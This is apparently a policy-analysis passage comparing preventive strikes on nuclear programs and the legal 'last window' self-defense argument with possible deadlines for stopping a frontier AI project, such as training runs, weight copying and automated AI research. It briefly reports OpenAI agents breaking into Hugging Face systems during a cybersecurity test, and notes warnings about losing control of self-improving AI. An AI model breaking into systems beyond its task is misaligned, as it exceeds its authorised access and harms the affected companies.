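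Syria is not known to have tried to replace the reactor. In an Arms Control Association article, Bennett Ramberg treats this as evidence that bombing can end a program if the country lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild. North Korea had helped design and build al-Kibar, and would have had to help again while intelligence agencies were watching for it. Civil war later made rebuilding almost impossible, but it began only in 2011, so it does not explain the first four years after the bombing. Assad's government also kept its uranium metal hidden until it fell, so it may still have wanted to make plutonium even though it had evidently lost the means.

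Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the program is. Countries at an early stage may give up, those that can already make fissile material may speed up, and those in between may do either. Iraq and Syria don't fit this pattern very well. Syria was arguably further along than Iraq had been in 1981, because it had a nearly finished reactor well suited to making plutonium and produced its own fuel. Yet Syria stopped and Iraq expanded. Iraq had more capacity to start again, with oil money and a larger body of scientists, and this seems to explain the difference better than the stage each program had reached.

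### Whether bombing delays a bomb

In a 2011 study of 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that peacetime attacks delayed the target's program only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because many missed their targets or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. Some attacks also deterred foreign suppliers, as the Osirak raid deterred France.

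The attacks that caused delay came well before a bomb was near. A government that waits for its last chance is therefore at a disadvantage, because by then the program is likely to have more sites, more trained people and less need of foreign help. But the finding about peacetime attacks depends on very few cases, and if Reiter's account of Osirak is right, one of the main ones was a doubtful success.

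### China and North Korea after the deadline

After China tested a bomb in October 1964, only some of what Kennedy's officials had feared happened. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, though it had also lost a border war to China two years before the Chinese test. Japan did not build a bomb. The test ban survived, and in 1972 President Nixon visited Beijing. Henry Rowen's forecast of Chinese intercontinental missiles within fifteen years was roughly right, but the missiles did not lead to the disaster that would have justified a war in 1964. Fuhrmann quotes the political scientist John Mueller, who thinks the spread of nuclear weapons has had "remarkably limited, perhaps even imperceptible, consequences". Mueller's view is too confident, because a single nuclear war would overturn it.

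China had passed the technical point of no return in August 1964, when its workers assembled a complete device, but American officials didn't know this. Bombers could still reach the plants, as Soviet officials evidently believed when they raised the idea of attacking them in 1969, but an attack became more dangerous as China's arsenal grew. The political deadline hardly mattered, because Lyndon Johnson's advisers had rejected an unprovoked attack a month before China's first test.

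North Korea is the clearest example of a program moving out of reach of an attack. Once it had reprocessed the fuel rods in 2003, no outsider knew where the plutonium was. Its 2006 test produced less than a kiloton, which left doubt about whether it had a working weapon, but later tests removed most of that doubt. By 2017 an attack had also become much more dangerous, because North Korea could respond with nuclear weapons. The politics did not change during this time, since South Korea had opposed a war since 1994.

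North Korea had begun to spread nuclear technology, one of the feared consequences, even before its first test, by helping Syria build the al-Kibar reactor. The test did not lead to war, and neither Japan nor South Korea has built a bomb. The 1994 deadline was also less final than it looked. The Belfer Center brief cites the Agreed Framework as evidence that engagement works better than isolation. That is a generous reading, since the United States accused North Korea of pursuing enrichment while the agreement was in force. Still, the agreement kept the fuel rods out of the reprocessing plant for about eight years, longer than the four or five years American planners had hoped to gain by bombing China.

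### Iran's reversible deadlines

Iran learned to enrich uranium in about 2006, a step that Israeli officials then called the point of no return. The step probably was irreversible, because bombing centrifuges doesn't remove what thousands of engineers know. But it did not make a nuclear weapon inevitable, as Iran is not known to have built one in the twenty years since.

Barak warned that Iran's nuclear program would enter a "zone of immunity", beyond the reach of attack. He was right about Israel, which still had no weapon that could destroy Fordow in 2025. But the United States at least badly damaged the plant that year, thirteen years after his warning. Even the largest American bombs seem unable to reach the uranium in the tunnels at Isfahan.

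Contrary to the warnings, an attack on Iran became less dangerous for Israel and politically easier. Hezbollah's rockets were much less of a threat by the end of 2024, and the United States went from restraining Israel to joining its attack. Anyone who had predicted in 2012 that an attack would soon become too dangerous or politically impossible would have been right only for a time.

Braut-Hegghammer warned in a 2011 brief that bombing Iran could speed up its pursuit of a weapon, because Iran could already produce fissile material. Iran is not known to have enriched uranium since June 2025, so there is no sign yet that she was right. But less than two years have passed, and Iran has kept inspectors out of its most important sites. Iraq's secret program made little progress in its first six years and still came within a few years of a bomb, and the inspectors who visited Iraq throughout that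 time did not find it.

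## Imminence and the last window in the law of self-defense

When Begin called June 1981 Israel's last opportunity to destroy Osirak, he was also offering a legal justification. International law forbids most uses of force, and its main exception, self-defense, depends on timing, so a state that attacks early has to explain why it could not wait. Some lawyers have since turned that explanation into a test, under which a state may use force when waiting would mean losing its last chance to defend itself effectively.

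### Article 51 and the *Caroline*

The UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against each other, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force, and states can defend themselves. *Article 51* of the Charter preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". Collective self-defense means helping another state that is under attack. A state that uses the right to self-defense must report to the Security Council immediately, so governments usually send the Council a letter after they attack.

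Strict readers stress the words "if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice took a similarly narrow view in *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986. Mary Ellen O'Connell of Notre Dame says in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* that preemptive strikes are always illegal unless the Security Council authorizes them. Other lawyers stress the word "inherent". They argue that the right is older than the Charter and always covered attacks about to begin.

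Their usual authority is the *Caroline* affair. In 1837 British forces from Canada crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The case is an odd basis for a rule about future attacks, because the rebels were already firing on the British frontier. One historian cited in *The Merits of the Case* also concluded that the raid "hardly met" Webster's requirements.

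Most lawyers now accept that a state may act against an imminent attack, according to Davit Khachatryan in Völkerrechtsblog's *Israel's Rising Lion* (2025). Few accept preventive self-defense, which the Bush administration invoked against Iraq, because it targets a more distant danger. The legal argument about attacking nuclear programs is therefore mostly about what "imminent" means.

### The last-window argument

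Webster's formula defines imminence by how soon an attack will come. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government argued that an enemy with weapons of mass destruction might attack without visible warning. In 2003 Michael Schmitt, a scholar of military law, proposed a different test, which he restated in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). He would allow force in the "last possible window of opportunity" before an attack that is "almost certainly going to occur".

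Schmitt's test has three conditions. The enemy must be able to attack, it must have irrevocably committed itself to attacking, and the defender must be about to lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. The defender must also have run out of peaceful options. If any of the three conditions is missing, Schmitt calls the defender's attack preventive, and therefore illegal without the Security Council's approval.

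Suppose the members of a terrorist group meet today to plan a bombing and will then scatter until they carry it out. The bombing may be months away, but the police may never find them together again. Attorney General Eric Holder used similar reasoning in 2012 to defend American strikes on individual terrorists.

That year Daniel Bethlehem, formerly the British Foreign Office's chief lawyer, published a set of principles on self-defense. His eighth principle lists five things to consider in judging imminence:

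- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
- the likely scale of the harm
- whether the defender will have other chances to act effectively with less harm to bystanders

The last chance is only one of Bethlehem's five considerations, whereas Schmitt requires it in every case. Bethlehem also wrote his principles for attacks by armed groups such as terrorists. Building a reactor does not show what a government intends to do in the way that past bombings show what an armed group intends.

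### Fitting a reactor to the test

Israel's case for bombing Osirak came two decades before Schmitt's article, but it can be arranged under his conditions.

| Condition | How the Osirak argument meets it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| An armed attack to prevent | Iraq would use a nuclear bomb against Israel | None, since a nuclear strike plainly qualifies |
| Commitment to attack | Iraqi leaders treated Israel as their enemy and wanted a bomb to confront it | Wanting a bomb is not a decision to use one |
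| Ability to attack | The reactor would produce plutonium for a bomb | Estimates of the time to a bomb ranged from one year to ten |
| Last chance of defense | Bombing a running reactor would spread fallout, so Israel had to act before start-up | Fallout would have become a serious danger only after a longer period of operation |
| No peaceful option | Five years of diplomacy had failed | France still controlled the fuel and had just elected a new president |

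The argument depends most on the third condition. Iraq had no bomb, so on an ordinary reading the Osirak strike fails it. Writing about Iran, Schmitt suggests extending the condition to a state that is likely to acquire the ability soon, especially if it could then hide the weapon. With that extension, the reactor's start-up date matters much more than the date of the expected attack. Israel acted at least a year early by Webster's measure, but only weeks before its chance expired by the last-window measure.

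Begin's concern about fallout fits Bethlehem's principles better than Schmitt's test. Israeli aircraft could still have reached the reactor after start-up, but an attack then might have harmed more Iraqi civilians, which is a factor under Bethlehem's principles.

### Osirak in the Security Council

In 1981 Israel defended the raid as anticipatory self-defense. On 19 June the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which "strongly condemns the military attack by Israel in clear violation of the Charter". The resolution called on Israel to refrain from such attacks in future but imposed no sanctions.

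The United States voted for the Security Council resolution condemning Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026) quotes the American reasoning that nobody had evidence that Iraq had launched an attack or was planning one, and that the ability to destroy another state "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis for the defensive use ...". Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, gave the Council a narrower reason, that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means.

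The first of these grounds would rule out attacking any reactor without evidence that its owner planned to use a bomb. Under Kirkpatrick's, Israel might have had a case if it had first given the new French government time to act. The Council did not choose between these grounds in its resolution, so the resolution doesn't strictly refute the last-window argument. It is still the best evidence of how governments regard the argument, because all fifteen members condemned the attack even though Israel had explained its deadline in detail.

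### What the silence about al-Kibar proves

Few governments protested when Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, so the law might seem to have changed. Customary international law develops from what states do, combined with their belief that the law allows or requires it (*opinio juris*).

Terry Gill, a professor of military law based in the Netherlands, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that silence is not evidence of such a belief. The attack on Al-Kibar is a good example. Israel claimed no legal right to attack at the time, and did not admit the attack until 2018. Syria denied having a reactor and had little wish to invite questions about one. Other governments therefore had no legal claim to accept or reject. Their silence might have meant approval, dislike of Assad or uncertainty about what had happened.

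The muted reaction does show that governments will sometimes tolerate an attack they would not call lawful. Gill thinks al-Kibar may belong in this category, along with NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo. He would excuse such attacks only if a negotiated settlement was practically impossible and the attacker used no more force than it needed. Israel destroyed a single building, which fits the second condition. The first is more doubtful, because President Bush wanted to send Assad an ultimatum and nobody found out how Assad would have answered.

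### The letters about Iran in 2025

Israel gave the Security Council a written justification four days after it began bombing Iran in June 2025. Its foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, wrote the letter, which appears in Danon (2025), *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*. Sa'ar called the operation a "measure of last resort" and "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". He also cited a threat of imminent missile and proxy attacks, and an "ongoing armed conflict". He referred to a "critical development" in Iran's weapons program without saying what it was, and he did not mention Article 51. Alexander Orakhelashvili (2025), in *Legal debate on the conflict between Israel and Iran*, called the letter "rather sparse on legal detail".

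Israeli officials described the attack differently. The defense minister, Israel Katz, called it preemptive. According to *Are Israel's actions in Iran illegal?*, Danny Danon, Israel's ambassador, told the Council it was a "preventative strike", the kind most lawyers consider illegal.

The United States cited Article 51 in a letter from its acting ambassador, Dorothy Shea (*Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*, 2025). She wrote that the American bombing was in collective self-defense of Israel and that Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith. She said the aim was to destroy Iran's ability to enrich uranium, and did not claim that Iran was about to launch a nuclear attack.

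In the United Nations' *Letter dated 30 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (2025), Iran's ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, replied with the strict reading of Article 51. He argued that neither Israel nor the United States had suffered an armed attack by Iran. However, Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel the year before. He also cited Resolution 487 as a condemnation of attacks on nuclear facilities in general, but the Council had condemned only one attack.

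Legal opinion was mostly against Israel. According to Middle East Eye, Marko Milanovic wrote on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, that the attack was "almost certainly illegal". Khachatryan thought Israel failed even the last-window test, because nobody had shown that Iran's leaders were committed to a nuclear attack or that June was the last chance to stop one. But an article in JUSTICE, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, found that Iran satisfied Bethlehem's factors. Schmitt thought one could reasonably argue either way, but that Israel's argument required a "somewhat liberal interpretation" of every condition.

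The talks with Iran were a particular problem for Israel's case. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after the attack, which is the best evidence that peaceful options remained. Schmitt points out that the planned meeting may also have lowered Iran's guard and so made that a good time to strike.

Israel's actual reasons for choosing the date raise another difficulty. Israeli officials said privately that they wanted to attack before Iran rebuilt its air defenses, and Katz said publicly that Iran was "more exposed than ever". Taken literally, the last-window argument covers these reasons, since Israel expected to lose its best chance of an effective attack. But an enemy's temporary weakness would then help make an attack lawful, and a state could create its own last window by destroying the enemy's air defenses, as Israel had done the previous October.

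Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates condemned the attack, while France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself without explaining how that right applied. Khachatryan worries that statements like the French and German ones make preventive force seem normal. But they probably did not change the law, because the ban on force is one of international law's most basic rules and, as Gill notes, a new exception would need the support of nearly all states.

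### Stopping a weapon and stopping an attack

The main objection to Sa'ar's argument is that he describes a last chance to prevent Iran from acquiring a nuclear weapon, not a last chance to prevent Iran from using one. Before using a weapon, Iran would have had to build it, fit it to a missile, decide to use it and prepare a launch. Israel could have tried to deter Iran throughout that time, and it might have had other chances to strike. Gill argues that ignoring these later steps makes self-defense "virtually synonymous with preventive war".

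Defenders answer first by pointing to Iran's intentions. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei had predicted or called for Israel's destruction for decades, most recently in May 2025. Schmitt argues that a state may take such threats seriously when the government making them also seems to be acquiring the means to carry them out. If the threats are ambiguous, he thinks the side that made them should bear the risk of misunderstanding.

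Their second answer is that a mistake about a nuclear attack could destroy Israel. Schmitt thinks this gives Israel more freedom to act on uncertain evidence, and Shea wrote that it would be "catastrophically dangerous" to assume that Iran would leave a bomb unused. Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, went further in an April 2026 memorandum, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He argued in a footnote that, in practice, the last effective opportunity to defend civilians against an Iranian nuclear attack would come before Iran obtained a weapon.

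These answers weaken the test they are meant to satisfy. Schmitt originally required that an attack be almost certain. If the scale of a possible attack can make up for doubt about whether it will come, a small probability is enough, and almost any hostile country's nuclear program becomes a lawful target. Egypt could then have claimed a right to bomb Dimona in 1967, and India to bomb Kahuta in the 1980s. China and North Korea both built nuclear weapons after American deadlines had passed, and neither has used one in an attack. Two cases can't show how Iran would behave, but they show that the last chance to stop a weapon can be very different from the last chance to stop an attack.

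Rubinstein also wrote that the law cannot require a state to wait until its enemy has a nuclear missile ready to launch. Gill would also let a state act before that point if it has persuasive evidence that the enemy will be able to attack in the foreseeable future and has taken concrete steps to prepare, and proof that no other option would work.

The defenders' strongest argument is that Iran might have assembled a bomb secretly and stored it underground, where Israel could neither see nor reach it. This is a good reason to accept weaker evidence of preparations than Webster would have required. But Israel still needed some evidence that Iran had decided to attack, and American intelligence agencies did not think Khamenei had even decided to build a bomb.

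### The claim that the war had already begun

The legal scholars Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany argue in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025) that Israel did not need to show that an attack was imminent in 2025, because it was already at war with Iran. They agree with Milanovic that preventive self-defense is unlawful. But they say that groups backed by Iran had been attacking Israel since October 2023, that Iran had fired missiles at Israel twice in 2024, and that its leaders were threatening to do so again. They treat all this as one war, in which Israel did not have to justify each new strike as if it were the first.

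Cohen and Shany still think that force must remain necessary and proportionate throughout a war. They concede that this requirement is difficult for Israel to meet, because it escalated sharply when fewer of Iran's allies were still fighting. Schmitt agrees that Israel and Iran were at war, but he thinks that attacking nuclear sites after a relative lull was a large enough change to need its own justification. If he is right, claiming an ongoing war does not avoid the question of imminence.

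The United States used the same claim to justify its February 2026 attack. Ambassador Michael Waltz called the attack "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" in the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). He added that any judgment of imminence had to consider decades of Iranian conduct. Israel also sent a letter, which this time invoked Article 51, according to *The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026). Six weeks later, Rubinstein wrote that the United States did not rely on imminence. He argued that once a war has begun, a state need not reassess whether each use of force is necessary and proportionate.

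He cited a 2016 speech by one of his predecessors, Brian Egan. But as Just Security points out, Egan was discussing armed groups, and he said only that a state need not show again that an attack is imminent, not that it could stop asking whether force was necessary. Egan also assumed that the first use of force had been lawful, so someone still has to establish who attacked first. That is disputed for 2024, because Iran's April missile attack followed a deadly Israeli strike on an Iranian government building in Damascus.

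The claim is weaker for 2026 than for 2025. President Trump announced an "Official END" to the fighting in June 2025, and that October the State Department listed it among the wars he had ended. Rubinstein replied that the two sides had only paused for negotiations and had kept planning for more fighting, but he identified no Iranian attack on either country in the eight months before February. Just Security notes that Russia and Ukraine were also in an armed conflict before 2022, and nobody thinks this made Russia's full-scale invasion lawful.

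Secretary of State Marco Rubio's explanation was that Iran would have hit American forces after an Israeli attack. That describes an imminent danger, but a state generally has no right to use force against another state's lawful self-defense. Rubio's argument therefore depends on either Israel's attack being lawful or Iran responding against a country that had taken no part in it. Milanovic told Middle East Eye that no Iranian attack was imminent "even on the broadest possible understanding" of the word.

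Iran also claimed self-defense in 2026. Its representative told the Security Council on 28 February that it would strike only American bases and assets, according to the United Nations' *10112th Meeting (PM)*. *Qatar Sends Ninth Identical Letter to UN, UNSC Regarding Iranian Aggression* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the Council later adopted Resolution 2817, with 136 co-sponsors, which condemned Iran's attacks on Qatar and neighboring countries. The United States can veto any resolution against itself, so the lack of a similar condemnation of the American and Israeli attack is weak evidence of whether that attack was legal.

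## Events in a frontier AI project that might mark a point of no return

Israel could name the weeks in which it expected the Osirak reactor to start operating. A government that wanted to stop a rival's frontier AI project would need to point to a similar event to argue, as Begin did, that it would lose its last chance by waiting. AI projects have events that can be dated, but attacking after most of them would be about as effective as attacking before. The changes that could end the chance to stop a project tend to be gradual or hidden.

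### Training runs, weights and data centers

A large AI model consists mainly of numbers called weights, sometimes hundreds of billions of them or more. In a training run, computers give the model text to predict or problems to solve, and adjust the weights slightly each time so that its answers improve. Developers usually start with huge amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the computers adjust the weights to make whatever led to success more likely. A major run can take weeks or months on many thousands of specialized chips, housed in data centers with their own cooling and large power supplies.

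When a training run ends, the result is a file. Anyone who copies the file has the model, although they still need chips to run it. Developers also use chips for much more than training finished models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of the research computing at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2024, while experiments took the rest.

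An event makes a good deadline for an attack if it happens on a specific date, outsiders can see it, it makes a later attack useless or more dangerous, and it gives enough warning to act.

| Event | Does it have a date? | Can outsiders see it? | Effect on a later attack | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion of a very large data center | Roughly, since centers open in stages | Yes | Small | Months or years |
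| Start of a major training run | Yes | Only if the developer announces it | None | Usually none |
| Automation of AI research | No | Partly, through published measures | Possibly large | Months, but hard to interpret |
| Declaration that a model has crossed a danger threshold | Yes | Yes | None | Days or weeks |
| Release or copying of weights | Yes | Release, yes; secret copying, often not | Useless against that model | Hours or none |
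| Dispersal or hardening of sites | No | Partly | More costly | Months or years |

### Data centers and protected sites

Outsiders can follow the construction of a large data center about as easily as that of a reactor, because satellites can photograph it for months before it opens. But the photographs can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast nuclear technology, which has observable infrastructure, with AI, whose civilian and military uses are often identical in function.

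Completing a data center also does little to protect it from attack. It contains nothing like the fission products in a reactor core, so bombing it a week after it opens would not contaminate a city. An attack would harm more bystanders as hospitals and businesses came to rely on the center, but that reliance would take time to develop.

A single center also loses importance quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a center that opened with 5 percent of that capacity would have 1.5 percent a year later if nobody expanded it.

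Dispersing or hardening the sites would do more to close the window. It would be the closest equivalent to Ehud Barak's zone of immunity, since the project would become harder to stop without necessarily coming closer to its goal. Karl Mueller's chapter in the same volume lists hardening, concealment and resilience as ways to make an attack look unlikely to succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, drawing on steps that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most valuable tasks.)

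Such a program would not finish on any particular day, and it would protect the sites only against certain weapons, as the mountain at Fordow did. Dispersal may be easier for AI research than for enrichment, because experiments are smaller than final training runs and developers can probably spread them over many ordinary data centers.

### Training runs that outsiders learn about late

OpenAI's training schedule in the summer of 2026 was unusually public. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In August OpenAI said it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, reports that the company restarted that run on 28 August.

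The restart had an exact date, but outsiders learned of it four days later, and only because the company told them. They waited much longer for news of training at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October. The training became public on 5 November, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a report on the company. The three runs ended within about four months, so it is also unclear which one a rival should have treated as decisive.

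Even a rival that knew when a training run would start would have little reason to hurry to attack before then. A run that has just begun has produced almost nothing, so destroying the chips halfway through would set the developer back more than destroying them on the first day. The end of the run is a more plausible deadline, because the developer then has a finished model that it can copy, though outsiders might see no change that day.

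### What a declared danger threshold changes

Some developers publish lists of dangerous capabilities and commit to stronger safeguards when a model reaches one of them. OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity is "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

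On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out that a coming model would reach the Critical level. The tests behind that conclusion were only a few days old. On 1 September, OpenAI said that the model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first at that level, so outsiders had 25 days' warning.

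The declaration is as public and as precisely dated as a nuclear test. But like China's test in 1964, it announced something that already existed. OpenAI had Astra's weights before it finished evaluating them, so an attack on 2 September would have been no less effective than one on 31 August. The declaration would be a better trigger for an attack than a deadline for one, because it could persuade a government to act but would not make it any harder to act later.

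Developers also write their own thresholds, run most of the tests and decide when to publish. Others may disagree about when a model has crossed a threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra as saying in November that Anthropic seemed to have already passed its own threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research.

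### The case for a turning point in AI research

The automation of AI research is the most serious candidate for a point of no return. Better models help researchers find better algorithms, which in turn produce better models. If this feedback loop became strong enough, a lead of a few months could grow into one that rivals could not close.

Some writers think such a lead could give a country a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way indefinitely in every area of power. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call it "not at all clear" that this is possible, since the leading country would need to protect itself against nuclear retaliation. If it were possible, an attack afterward might fail completely, and the moment the loop took hold would be a real deadline. Developers might also lose the ability to stop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns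 that full self-improvement could increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems.

Anthropic has tried to measure AI's involvement in its own AI research and development on a scale from 0, for none, to 5, for work that AI does with no human in the loop. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of the work at this level rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. None of the work was at level 5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the field has no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to rate AI's work carries its own risk.

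The measure shows who does the work but provides little evidence of whether the work gets done faster. METR examined the pace of progress during 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's staff and data. It estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

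The estimate is less firm than its confidence interval suggests. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than open-ended research. Readers also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted it, describing it as information that could help other developers.

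The acceleration surprised some specialists. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. If specialists were that far off, a foreign intelligence agency could easily miss the change or detect it late.

### Why the loop may not run away

Faster progress does not mean that progress will keep getting faster by itself. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for a loop that would keep speeding up AI progress even if the developer added no staff or chips. In a simplified version of their model, this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

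- **The return to research**, or how much algorithms improve, in percent, when research effort rises by 1 percent. The economists put it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
- **The help from better models**, or how much research effort rises with each point a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Nobody has measured this well.
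- **The gain from better algorithms**, which is about 6.5 in the units of that index. A 1 percent improvement in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional point raises research productivity by more than about 15 percent (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

To estimate the actual figure, the economists compared two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. The economists think the staff probably overestimated their gains, so the true figure may be lower.

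At 9 percent, the loop has about 60 percent of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Suppose a company permanently increases its research effort by 10 percent. The resulting better models eventually add another 6 percent, those add 3.6 percent, and so on, until the total increase levels off near 25 percent. A loop like this can speed up research a great deal without becoming a point of no return.

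That estimate dates from September, and the economists thought the return was rising. In November METR reported that Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model scores 5 points higher than Mythos 5, that doubling works out to about 15 percent per point, right at the threshold. If it scores 10 points higher, the gain is only 7 percent per point. Even the 15 percent figure would overstate the strength of the loop, because the answers came from informal polls and research also depends on computing power, which doesn't increase just because employees are more productive. Still, the loop could be close enough to the threshold that outsiders can't tell which side it is on.

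Bottlenecks could also turn an apparent takeoff into a temporary spurt. Suppose training requires two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper reduces the total cost from 100 to 55, and making it free reduces the total to 50, so overall efficiency can never more than double. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares today's AI agents to robots picking the low-hanging fruit. Shortages of computing power or good data could also slow progress, as could politics. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

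None of these obstacles is certain to stop the loop. In a research note published by METR (2026), two researchers who co-wrote the paper said that the evidence for any single bottleneck was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Steady progress in public, faster progress inside

Public measures show rapid but fairly steady progress. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The figure was 109 days with an older set of tasks, so a change in the test can also make progress appear to speed up or slow down.

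Anthropic's unreleased models suggest a sharper change than public models do. According to thezvi, they make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, which someone could argue from public models alone. This helps reconcile METR's doubling with the steadier public index, as does the lower estimate of 1.4 when other companies' models are counted.

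A new model may change how an AI laboratory works within weeks, while people outside see the effect only when the company publishes a chart. Willison (2026) discusses an OpenAI chart of the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents. Spending stayed at around $150 to $165 into July 2026, then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess is that employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

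The start of a self-sustaining loop in AI research would resemble uranium enrichment more than the start-up of a reactor. Even if the loop took hold on a particular day, research that day would look almost the same as the day before, because the growth rate would only have begun to rise. Analysts might identify the date months later from data they did not have at the time. A government deciding whether to attack might therefore be unable to use the turning point as a deadline, even if it were real.

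### Releasing weights compared with fueling a reactor

The release of a model's weights comes closest to setting a date after which an attack can no longer eliminate the model. Some companies post weights online for anyone to download, and once other people have saved copies, those copies would survive the destruction of the developer's data centers. Stealing the weights or secretly moving them to another country has the same effect, though perhaps only the people involved know when it happened.

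Fueling a reactor and releasing a model's weights could each end the chance to attack, but for nearly opposite reasons. Begin feared that bombing Osirak after it was fueled would work but do too much harm. Bombing a data center after its weights had spread would be no more dangerous to people nearby than bombing it earlier, but it would accomplish too little because the copies would survive.

The two events also differ in how much warning they give. Israel had months to argue about when Osirak would start. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. Developers presumably also keep backups in more than one place. The chance to destroy a finished model by bombing a single site may therefore disappear as soon as training ends, long before any public release.

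The nearest nuclear equivalent to completing a training run is North Korea's reprocessing of its fuel rods in 2003. Reprocessing produces plutonium and training produces model weights, and both are ready to use and easy to hide. But weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied without limit, so a developer can use or sell them without having any less.

A copied model still needs chips to run. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at once on its most-used internal platform, and someone with the same weights but few chips could not do research on that scale. Destroying data centers would therefore delay the next model even after the current one had been copied, and at the recent pace of progress the copy would soon be outdated. A government worried about something an existing model could already do, such as break into well-protected computers, would probably lose its chance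 to prevent it once a copy was stored elsewhere. If the government was more worried about future models, it would still have reason to attack the data centers after the copying, so the copying would not be a deadline for an attack.

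## Whether governments would see such an event and attack

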